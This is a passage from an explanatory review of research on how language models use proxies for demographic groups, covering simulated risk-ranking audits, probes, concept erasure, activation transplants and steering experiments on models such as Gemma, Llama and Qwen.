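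### Reliance barely followed the evidence

Wu and Xiao raised the proxies' contribution to true risk in four steps. The table gives each PSE, in percentage points, for proxies with neutral names such as "oxidative stress ratio".

| Reference learner | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | 21 | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| 13 | 26 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
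| 23 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 32 |

In the top row the proxies predict nothing, but all four models still rely on them. In the bottom row the proxies account for about a third of the variation in risk, yet the models rely on them about as much. An auditor who saw only the size of the effect would treat DeepSeek's 24 points in the top row and 21 points in the bottom row as the same result, even though the first is entirely excess and the second is about right.

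Wu and Xiao summarised the adjustment by fitting a line, PSE(model) = α + γ × PSE(learner). A slope γ of 1 would mean the model adjusts as much as the learner does, and 0 would mean it doesn't adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 when pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen, with both neutral and social field names. GPT's slopes were similar in the main test, but a repeat with two runs per prompt gave 0.28.

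The models were also bad at the task overall. When the proxies predicted nothing, the models misranked 30% to 38% of the pairs, while the regression misranked 2%. Their reliance on the proxies was nearly as high (20 to 23 points) when the prompt gave no examples and said only that higher values meant greater severity. A model that counts every field and treats every high number as a sign of severity would behave much like this. When the researchers gave Sonnet the scoring rule with its weights, its reliance on the proxies dropped to exactly zero. The models seem to have trouble learning from the examples which fields matter.

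Only some language models adjust too little to the information they are given. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources and swapped which source had the better track record. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source every time, but the swap changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. Laubrock studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. When told how common AI texts were, models that had received only their initial training adjusted too little, while most models trained further to be assistants adjusted too much.

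### Reading a label as a scale

A social stereotype could not have produced the excess in the top row, because the hidden group is an arbitrary division in a simulation. The models' choices still favoured one group for no medical reason, as they would if the models treated high numbers as a sign of need.

Wu and Xiao's comparison of numbered levels with two-letter codes, described earlier, tests this explanation. The proxies in this comparison also predicted nothing. The table gives the results for all four models in percentage points.

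| Model | Levels | Codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

GPT's figures are averages of two runs, and in one of them the codes had slightly more effect than the levels. Qwen's reliance on the proxies was still 10 points with codes, so a readable order can't be the only cause of that reliance.

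*Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that language models' predictions from data change with variable names, the order of rows and columns, and the data format, none of which should matter. Wu and Xiao show that this kind of sensitivity can correlate with social group. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores all have a readable order and tend to correlate with group membership.

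An investigator who suspects a stereotype should therefore first check how the labels are displayed. Wu and Xiao recommend replacing ordered labels with unordered ones to see whether reliance falls, which takes little effort and needs no retraining. The result is easiest to interpret when the labels mean nothing in themselves. Replacing "deprivation level 4" with "QX" removes the order, but it also hides that the area is poor, and a stereotype would depend on that information. With real districts, it is better to leave the names visible and shuffle the numbers.

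### A test on hospital records

Wu and Xiao also used real records of diabetes patients discharged from US hospitals. Sonnet chose which of two patients should get a follow-up call first. The proxies were the patient's payer, such as a private insurer or Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and the source of the admission. Neither counted towards the risk score. Wu and Xiao replaced both with values typical of the other racial group, Black or white, and never showed the model the patient's race.

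Across 1,200 pairs, the replacement changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. It left the payer indicator unchanged for 1,158 of the 1,200 target patients, so the result is little evidence of how Sonnet uses the payer, even though it matches what the display explanation predicts for categories with no order.

A further test changed the payer directly, from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, under a new scoring rule in which Medicaid did predict risk. The full-information reference moved by 10.4 points, and Sonnet's answer moved by 40.3. Payers have no numerical order, so the 30-point excess is hard to explain by Sonnet reading them as a scale. Sonnet might associate Medicaid with poverty and poor health, or it might have over-learned the pattern from the eighty examples, whose scores followed the new rule. The test can't distinguish between these explanations,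 so a stereotype remains a possible cause here, whereas it wasn't for "oxidative stress ratio".

### Fields with social names

Wu and Xiao gave the proxy fields social names, such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score", but kept the numbers the same. When the prompt had no examples and the proxies predicted nothing, all four models relied on the renamed fields less. Reliance fell by 6.6 points for DeepSeek, 9.1 for Qwen, 15.2 for GPT and 20.7 for Sonnet. If stereotypes had driven the models' reliance, the social names should have increased it.

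One explanation is that the models interpret the fields by their names. A high community health index suggests that a patient needs less help, which contradicts the prompt's statement that higher values are worse. Of the four social names in the twelve-field version, two suggest greater need when the number is high (residential risk and occupational exposure) and two suggest less (community health and access to care). A model that took the names literally might therefore have an average effect near zero, and Sonnet's was −1.0.

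The other explanation is that the models learned caution in training. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fail to acknowledge relevant group differences because of "Fairness Heuristic Substitution", in which they replace a hard question with an easy one. Such a model might avoid anything that sounds like a social category, whether or not it predicts the outcome. Sonnet's results with eighteen fields give this some support. That version added two pairs of task fields and two more social proxies, household density and dependence on public transport. Both proxies suggest greater need, but Sonnet's reliance stayed slightly below zero.

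Such caution can also cause errors. When the proxies did predict risk, the social names pushed Sonnet 10 to 12 points below the full-information reference. With eighty examples in the prompt, any caution disappeared, and Sonnet's reliance on the socially named fields rose to 18.6 points although they still predicted nothing. Wu and Xiao conclude that their design can't separate the two explanations. A better test would use only social names for which a high number clearly means greater need.

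### What a reference cannot settle

Whether a model's reliance on a proxy counts as excessive depends on the reference it is compared with. Wu and Xiao's regression has an advantage over the language models because it assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields, which is true in this simulation. Even so, its own PSE was −5 points in the test with levels and codes, although the proxies had no effect on true risk. Real outcomes may not follow a weighted sum, and two reasonable learners could then disagree about how much to rely on a field.

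The models' answers were also unstable. DeepSeek often changed its choice when the two patients traded places in the prompt. Among only the pairs where it didn't, its excess reliance falls from 24 points to about 3. Wu and Xiao reply that these pairs are a different population, not the original one with the noise removed. That is a fair point, but the drop still makes DeepSeek's result the least secure of the four, since the other models' effects shrank less.

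Relying on a proxy may be unfair or unlawful even when the evidence fully supports it, and Wu and Xiao leave that question open. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether a man or a woman at a hospital was more likely to be the doctor rather than the nurse. The models combined base rates and new evidence almost as probability theory requires, but then condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, more strongly than human participants had. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' responses could also reflect a consistent view that an estimate can be accurate and still be wrong to act on or voice.

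### Does discouraging proxies cost accuracy?

Johnson thinks that the best available predictors will often be proxies for marginalised groups, because oppression has shaped so much of society. For example, women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but wrote about 14% to 16% of the published philosophy papers in the research she cites. A hiring committee that relies on publication records will therefore disadvantage women. If it ignores those records, it loses a reasonable guide to academic success as universities usually measure it.

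This dilemma applies only to warranted reliance. Suppose a proxy *P* has a true weight β, a model gives it the weight *b*, and *P* is unrelated to the other features. If the model's average prediction is right, the wrong weight adds (b − β)² × Var(P) to its mean squared error. Removing the proxy adds β² × Var(P) instead. Removal therefore makes the model more accurate whenever *b* is more than twice a positive β, as it was for the lender that gave a district three times its true weight. Reducing *b* to β improves accuracy even more, and accuracy starts to fall only when the weight drops below β.

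Wu and Xiao also found that a model can rely less on the proxy without becoming less accurate. In the twelve-field test without examples, the social names cut Sonnet's reliance from 20 points to −1, and its error rate fell from 35% to 31%. Across Sonnet's conditions, the correlation between reliance and excess error was only 0.26 (interval −0.12 to 0.56) after adjusting for the number of fields.

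Accuracy can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the proxy. Qwen's accuracy rose by 15 points when the simulation made the proxies predictive, but it would have gained 12 of those points without changing any of its choices, because it already relied on the proxies. Zhang and colleagues found that models with near-perfect scores on questions with a verified answer used very different cues when the answer was uncertain. A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a proxy appropriately.

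When a proxy predicts the outcome, Sharma suggests adjusting it as an alternative to deleting it. For example, the length of a person's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, and a lender could cap the longest histories so that they no longer identify older applicants. In Sharma's tests, adjusted features kept some of the predictive value that deletion would have lost.

Johnson also points out that standards of accuracy themselves come from an unequal society. No simulation can test this part of her dilemma, because simulated risk has no social history. If past tenure committees undervalued women's work, a model that accurately predicts their decisions will undervalue it too. A reference learner fitted to those decisions would then make the model's reliance on publication records look warranted.

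## Testing whether the model infers the group from the proxy

A model that gives lower scores to résumés mentioning netball might infer that the applicants are women and then apply a stereotype, or it might link netball directly to low scores. As with the two versions of the lender's model, editing the input won't show which it does, so an investigator has to look inside the model for signs that it infers the group.

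The simplest way to find out what a model infers is to ask it. All the models in Chen and Xiao's study named the intended group when a résumé's clues were most obvious, but with the faintest clues their success rates ranged from 9% to 69%. Researchers also use probes, because a model may work out the group only because someone asked, or decline to name a group that its activations reveal.

### How to train and check a probe

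To train a probe, a researcher needs texts from people whose groups are known. The researcher runs each text through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the group from them. A typical linear probe is

Pr(group = c | h) = softmax(Wᵀh + b)_c,

where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and softmax turns a score for each group into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts.

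A flexible probe can be highly accurate without finding anything meaningful in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second, control probe on the same activations with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for a task about the colours of objects put the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. But there were only about eight possible colours, and the control probes did at least as well.

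*Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that researchers comparing two sets of texts also build the best possible classifier from the texts' surface differences, as a control. If simple word counts identify women's messages as accurately as the probe does, the probe may be detecting only differences in wording.

Passing both checks still doesn't show that the model uses the information, because whatever a text reveals about its author can remain in the activations whether or not the model needs it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need for its task.

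### Stereotypical interests in invented conversations

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether chat models infer a user's group from stereotypical interests. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice over six rounds, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers counted miso soup, for example, as stereotypically Asian and bread as neutral. Only some users stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status at the start.

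The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so the training texts contained no stereotypes. They included a "no information" class for users who had stated nothing. If such a probe classifies a user as Asian after a conversation about miso soup, the association must come from the language model.

When users hadn't stated their race, stereotypically Asian interests raised the share of conversations that the probe classified as Asian from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma and from zero to 24.6% for Llama. Yet when users asked the models directly about their demographics, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

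Stating an identity reduced these inferences but didn't always prevent them. Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when a user's interests were stereotypical of another gender. Stereotypical interests affected Gemma more. For users who had said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe favoured the stereotyped group (56% to 74%) over the stated one (24% to 39%). Gemma also named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often in its answers to indirect questions.

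Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. Afterwards, the stated group was the model's most probable description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The models' answers also mentioned that group more often. For users who had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. One possible reason is that the probe had learned to recognise a bare greeting, which may be quite different from having no assumptions about the user.

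There are two reasons for caution about the inferences themselves. First, the researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is" (or another attribute) before reading the activations, so the model may have inferred the group only at that point. Second, a conversation about miso soup is partly about Asia, whatever the user's race, so the probe may have detected the topic rather than a conclusion about the user. This second concern applies less to gender, because clothing design, one of the stereotypically female hobbies, is not itself a topic about women.

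### Real conversations reveal much less

Real users seldom include six stereotypes in one chat. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographics. Probes on Gemma and Llama usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much, with best F1 scores of about 0.4 when choosing among all the groups and 0.7 when choosing between two. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven attributes of the users. Gender and English proficiency were the only two it guessed better than it would have by always naming the most common group.

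The topic of a conversation predicted the models' later advice far better than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches. Younger people talked about job searches more, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. The causal graph could be age → topic → salary, without the model inferring the user's age.

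Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of users' demographics by only about 14%, so topic doesn't fully explain that influence. The group differences were also small. The largest gap in recommended salary between two groups was $571, while recommendations after individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

### Labels and countries in clinical notes

If a model has a single representation of a racial group, both the group's label and a proxy for the group should activate it. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared labels with proxies using sentences from real clinical notes. Some sentences stated a patient's race, and others only implied it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The researchers trained separate probes on the direct and indirect mentions in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

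They then looked for individual neurons that contribute to what the probes read. Each neuron *j* in the relevant part of a layer adds *aⱼvⱼ* to the activations, where *vⱼ* is a fixed vector and *aⱼ* is how strongly the neuron responds to the current text. Hu and colleagues compared each neuron's vector with the probe's direction *w_c* for group *c*, using the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (w_c · vⱼ) / (‖w_c‖ ‖vⱼ‖).

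They took the 20 highest-scoring neurons from the last four layers, checked which words each one makes more likely, and kept those whose words clearly fitted the group.

The direct probes pointed to group labels such as "Asian", "African" and "black", while the indirect probes pointed to places and nationalities. For white patients these were mainly Russian and Eastern European, because Russian was the language mentioned most often for white patients in the data. For Black patients they included Haiti and the Caribbean. The indirect "white" probe is closer to a detector of Russian speakers, but an investigator could easily mistake it for evidence that the model inferred race. There was some overlap between the two kinds of probe, as a neuron in Llama that promotes "African" and "Afro" appeared in the results for both.

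Hu and colleagues next asked the models to choose a patient's race from the indirect mentions. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same kind of mistake 27 times, and Mistral misclassified 16 white patients as Black. To test whether the neurons were responsible, the researchers made their activations strongly negative by multiplying positive values by −5 and negative values by 5.

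Doing this to the neurons from the direct probes eliminated the main wrong answer in the cases tested. Qwen then got all of these cases right, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Doing it to the neurons from the indirect probes left much of the error. Hu and colleagues suggest that many parts of a network can process a clue such as a language or country, so the rest of the network compensates when a few neurons change. Intervening more strongly didn't solve the problem, because multiplying by 20 made Qwen give no usable answer 63% of the time.

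The difference may have a simpler explanation. The task requires the model to write a racial label, and the direct neurons, which are near the end of the network, promote those labels. Suppressing a neuron that promotes the word "Asian" will make "Asian" a less likely answer even if the model's inference about the patient hasn't changed. Also, the "bias" in this experiment is a mistake about race, which could be harmless if the model never uses race to recommend a treatment. Hu and colleagues didn't test treatment decisions.

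### Inferring expertise instead of a group

A model might not represent the group at all but still represent the trait that a stereotype attributes to it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of the user's expertise. They averaged a model's activations over sentences typical of experts, subtracted the average over sentences typical of novices, and called the resulting direction *e*. The expertise score for a prompt is then how far its activation *h* extends in that direction:

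E = (h · e) / ‖e‖.

Adding *e* to the activations made the models' answers harder to read, as one would expect if the models were writing for an expert. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring from about 50% to 75%, while subtracting *e* lowered the share to 25%.

The researchers then attached statements such as "I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about work in 20 professions. The expertise scores varied more between demographic groups than answer difficulty did. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, gave relatively high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, contrary to the usual stereotypes. However, the paper reports no significant differences by race or gender in its main comparison, so its evidence for a hidden racial bias is weaker than its title suggests.

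Income had a clearer effect on the answers, which were generally more complex for high-income users. Inferred expertise can't easily explain this in Gemma-2-9B, where low-income users had the higher expertise scores.

These prompts stated the group outright, so they don't test a proxy. The hiring task used names as the proxy, since nothing else in the 111 résumés signalled race or gender. In that task, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences between groups in hiring rates or expertise scores.

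### When a model reads "black" as a colour

So far, stronger evidence that a model inferred the group has given more reason to suspect a stereotype. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where the opposite holds. They compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In explicit tests, they asked how strongly the model agreed that black is related to a word such as "revolver". In implicit tests, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

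Alignment reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1% in the 70B model. In the implicit tests, it raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues used the smaller 8B version to find out how the models interpreted the words. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The table's last column gives the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive number means the model leaned towards colour.

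| Wording of the implicit test | Biased pairings (aligned 70B) | Leaning towards colour (aligned 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | 91.4% | 0.188 |
| Colour stated | 93.6% | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% | −0.345 |

The aligned model treated the bare words almost exactly as it treated words that clearly referred to colours. The unaligned model slightly favoured the racial meaning. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment teaches a model to suppress stereotypes once it represents race, so a model that doesn't represent race never activates the safeguard.

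They tested this by making the 8B model represent race. Replacing its activations for the two words with those from an unambiguous phrase about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. The results are strong, but nobody located the safeguard itself.

It is less clear that the original pairings express a stereotype about Black people. Guns are often black, and English has words like "blackmail", so a model that treats "black" as a colour might be reproducing these associations instead. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable if the concern is how readers will interpret the output, but it doesn't establish where the association came from.

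The result for names also limits how far the finding applies to proxies. When given names, the aligned model represented race, and the share of its pairings that were biased fell below 50%. Race-blindness may therefore be a problem mainly for ambiguous words. But the study gives investigators a reason not to assume that removing a model's representation of an inferred group will reduce bias, since in some models this could disable whatever was limiting the bias.

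### No inferred group, or a failed search?

When a cue affects the output but a probe finds no representation of the group, the model may be going from the cue to the conclusion without representing the group, which would be a truly implicit bias in Johnson's sense. Alternatively, the probe may have missed the representation. As *Excess Separability* points out, a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked.

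If names, dialect and explicit labels all affected a model's answers by leading it to infer the same group, they should change its answers to the same questions in roughly the same way. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the effects of names and explicit labels had a correlation of about 0.84, but the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other cues. This is some evidence that dialect affects answers largely in some other way. The similarity between names and labels may partly reflect their format, since both appeared in the same kind of note at the start of the prompt.

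Measuring the total change a cue causes inside the model also can't show whether the model inferred the user's group. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, subtracted a model's activations after a neutral conversation from those after a matching one with demographic cues. In the strongest case, the size of this difference correlated at 0.87 with how much the model's film recommendations changed. But a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, could change the recommendations through its subject matter alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this effect from an inference about the user.

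A better test is to erase the group information and see whether the cue still affects the model's output. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that deleting the direction a probe found is not enough. Suppose a model stores the group *y* twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. In one small network, the original probe was 98.7% accurate, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after the deletion. Jiang recommends repeatedly fitting a new probe and deleting the direction it finds until new probes do no better than chance, then comparing the effect on the model with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

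For a proxy such as dialect, the test could go like this:

1. Train probes on other cues to the same group, such as names and explicit labels. A probe trained on dialect might find only the grammar, and erasing that would remove the cue itself.
2. Erase what the probes find, and repeat until new ones fail. Do this at every layer where the group is readable, or a later layer may simply work it out again from the text.
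3. Swap the dialect and measure the gap in outputs before the erasure, after it, and after erasing random directions instead.

If the gap survives, that is evidence that the transition bypasses any representation of the group that the cues share. If the gap shrinks far more than with random directions, the dialect probably affected the output through a shared representation that the first probe missed. The lender's version A would lose most of its gap, and version B would lose none. If the gap grows, that would fit Sun and colleagues' account, in which representing race helps a model suppress the stereotype.

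However, the erasure may be incomplete. When Jiang applied the method to larger, pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reduced the accuracy of new probes to chance before reaching the limit on deletions. Information can also survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) extends erasure to such cases, but warns that erasing too little can give a false sense of protection. An investigator should therefore report how well new probes, including nonlinear ones, can still identify the group after the erasure. If they do much better than chance, a surviving gap doesn't show that the model reached its conclusion from the dialect without inferring the group.

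## Testing whether the inferred group changes the output

Researchers can test whether a model uses an applicant's group by erasing all the information about the group that probes can read, but this is an imprecise test. They can also copy a single activation from one run into another and measure how much of the effect of the cue that suggests the group carries over.

### Transplanting one activation

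In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace this method to Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), who used it to study gender bias. They illustrate it with the prompt "The technician told the customer that she". "She" refers to the customer if the model continues with "could pay with cash", and to the technician if it continues with "had completed the repair". The measure of bias is the probability of the repair continuation divided by that of the cash continuation. A ratio below 1 means the model leans towards the stereotype.

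The test has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt and record the ratio.
2. Run the prompt with "he" instead of "she" and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. The rest of the network then computes its output as usual.
4. Divide the new ratio by the original one and subtract 1.

Suppose the ratio is 0.4 for "she" and 1.2 for "he", and transplanting one component raises the ratio for "she" to 0.6. The component's effect is 0.6 / 0.4 − 1 = 0.5. Changing the pronoun has an effect of 1.2 / 0.4 − 1 = 2, so a quarter of the total effect passes through this component. The component could be a layer, a neuron or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another).

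The transplant measures the natural indirect effect because it creates R(a₀, M(a₁)), a combination that nobody can observe in a person. The researcher sets both the input and the activation, so unmeasured common causes don't confound the estimate.

Yan, Wu and Le used a similar test to find the layers through which demographic cues affect film recommendations. They ran a conversation with cues, a matching neutral one, and the neutral one with a single layer's activation transplanted from the first. Each layer's score is

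share = 1 − D(transplanted, cued) / D(neutral, cued),

where D measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are. If the neutral and cued runs are 0.30 apart and the transplant reduces the distance to 0.09, the layer's share is 0.70. The researchers left out the 40% of conversations in which the cue had changed the output least, because dividing by a distance near zero gives meaningless shares.

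A high share in the last few layers is weak evidence that an inferred group affected the output. By then, the activation at the end of the prompt largely contains the answer the model is about to give, so transplanting it will change the output regardless of what produced that answer. A high share is better evidence in earlier layers, or in a component that the researcher has separately linked to the group.

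### Components that act together

Most tracing studies transplant one component at a time. Yan, Wei and colleagues found pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose joint effect on bias was larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Transplanting components one at a time misses these interactions and can badly mislead an investigator.

| How the heads combine | Transplant head A into the original run | Swap the cue but keep head A at its original value |
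|---|---|---|
| Their effects add equally | Half the effect appears | Half the effect disappears |
| Either head is enough | The whole effect appears | None of it disappears |
| Both heads are needed | None of it appears | The whole effect disappears |

If either head alone can produce the effect, an investigator who only tries to block it will wrongly conclude that head A plays no role. Only trying to reproduce the effect leads to the same mistake when both heads are needed. Running both tests reveals the problem, but only for components the investigator has thought to test.

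Testing every combination is impossible. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,200 attention heads, which form more than a trillion trillion different sets of ten. Yan, Wei and colleagues therefore let each component *i* be partly transplanted:

h̄ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) × (its normal activation) + mᵢ × (its activation from the swapped run).

The method gives each component a value *m* between 0 and 1, adjusts all the values at once to increase the effect on bias, and adds a penalty that gradually forces each value to 0 or 1. The components with *m* = 1 form the selected set. On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this was 229 times faster than repeatedly adding the best remaining component, and nearly as effective.

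Cues can also interact. Yan, Wu and Le found that when conversations contained cues to two attributes, such as race and age, recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than one would predict from the separate effects.

### Actual and potential influence

An inferred group's actual influence is easy to confuse with its potential influence. The group has actual influence if it produces the bias that an audit has observed, and potential influence if amplifying it could change the output.

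To measure how much the inferred group actually affects the output, an investigator swaps the cue but holds the model's representation of the group at its original value. The gap shrinks by the amount that depended on that representation. In version A of the lender's model, this would remove two thirds of the drop.

The inferred group can have a potential influence on the output without actually influencing it. Suppose the lender's model penalised applicants only if it estimated their probability of belonging to group 1 at above 0.95, and no applicant's estimate was above 0.8. The penalty would never apply, so it would contribute nothing to the gap, but steering the estimate up to 1 would lower every applicant's prediction.

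Potential influence still matters if the concern is that unusual inputs or later training might activate a dormant rule. But it can't explain a gap in the model's ordinary outputs, let alone show that one exists.

### Equal approvals and different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) give the clearest case of potential influence in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

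The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. It made different decisions in 22 pairs, approving only the white applicant in 12 and only the Black applicant in 10. The formula for matched pairs gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for the gap, so any average effect of the names on approvals was very small.

Inside the model, the names did make a difference. At each layer *l*, the researchers subtracted the activation for the white name from the activation for the Black name and averaged over all pairs:

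μˡ = (1/N) Σ (hˡ_Black − hˡ_white).

The length of this vector rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it just before answering.

The vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, which suggests that most of its growth between those layers came from activations in general getting larger. The fall at the end may come from the rescaling that networks of this kind apply to their activations just before producing an answer.

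The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of the vector, α × μˡ, while it processed 100 of the pairs. Without steering, it had approved 32 of the white applicants. With α at 40, steering towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. The other combinations had far less effect. For example, when the researchers steered towards the white average, the model approved few of the applicants with Black names it had previously denied.

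Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the study on two other models, which also approved the two groups at similar rates. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had the opposite asymmetry, with steering most effective on applications with Black names. If Gemma's result revealed a stereotype about Black borrowers, one would expect Qwen to show the same asymmetry. Steering Llama-3.1-8B produced no reliable reversals.

The asymmetry may be weaker evidence about race than it seems. A vector that lowers the chance of approval in one direction should raise it in the other, so approved Black applicants steered towards the white average should stay approved. The fair comparison is with denied Black applicants, who may have been further from the threshold. Suppose the model's preference for approval is +2 for the approved applicants and −6 for the denied ones, and steering shifts it by 3 in either direction. Every approval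 then becomes a denial, but no denial becomes an approval. Measuring the change in the model's preference, rather than counting reversals, would show whether the influence is asymmetric.

Finally, the researchers used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for features that differed between the two sets of names. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that the model may spread racial information over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. The autoencoders' reconstruction error could also hide a difference of 1%.

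### Steering beyond normal activations

Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activations by μ on average. Steering with α = 40 moves them forty times as far, or roughly 40% of their normal size. Such activations may never have occurred in training, so the network's response to them may not resemble its behavior on real applications.

The result could also occur without a mechanism that suppresses race. If the effect of steering is roughly proportional to α, an ordinary name change has a fortieth of the effect that reversed the decisions. That may be too weak to change the decision unless an application is almost exactly on the threshold.

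An investigator can guard against this by working out how far real inputs extend along the vector. For each real application, the position is

h · μ / ‖μ‖,

and steering should stay within the range of positions that real applications occupy. Any effect beyond this range is evidence of potential influence only.

Steering tests also need a comparison with other vectors of the same length, because any large enough push might change the answer. For comparison, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors built from pairs of names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those vectors were also shorter, so multiplying them by the same α gives a weaker push. In another test, they inserted the vector from layer 46 at layer 24, which reversed every approval with α at only 10, and they concluded that the later layers contain a real racial signal. That vector is much longer than layer 24's own, though,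 so a smaller α would be enough even if the two were equally informative.

The model should also still be able to do the task. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Llama at its sensitive layers, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 50%, so they didn't treat its decisions as meaningful.

### Groups a model represents but barely uses

*Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) examines the gap between what a model encodes about groups and what affects its output. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separates three properties that people tend to treat as one: whether a probe can read the group from the activations, whether the model's internal arrangement of groups is faithful (groups with similar opinions are close together), and whether the model uses this information when it answers.

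Robbani tested all three on Mistral-7B, using 169 combinations of attributes such as age and political party, and compared the model with real answers to American opinion surveys. For some attributes, the arrangement of groups in the best attention heads matched the real differences well, with correlations up to about 0.63. One head in layer 11 did significantly better than chance for all six types of combination.

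The model's answers barely depended on the identity it was given. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their average error. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 actually differed by 11 points, but changing the age in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

Transplants gave similar results. For combinations of race and political ideology, transplanting all 32 heads of layer 11 recovered 42% of the effect of changing the whole identity. This was the only result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although the arrangement of these groups was among the least faithful. The evidence was only suggestive for age and party, whose arrangement was among the most faithful. Transplanting only the best head never helped, and for race and religion it moved the answers in the wrong direction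 in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

Transplanting several layers at once might reveal more, because Robbani changed only one layer at a time and the model may store the same information in several. But no transplant could reveal a large actual influence here, because replacing the whole identity had so little effect on the output. It therefore makes sense to measure a cue's effect before looking for what mediates it.

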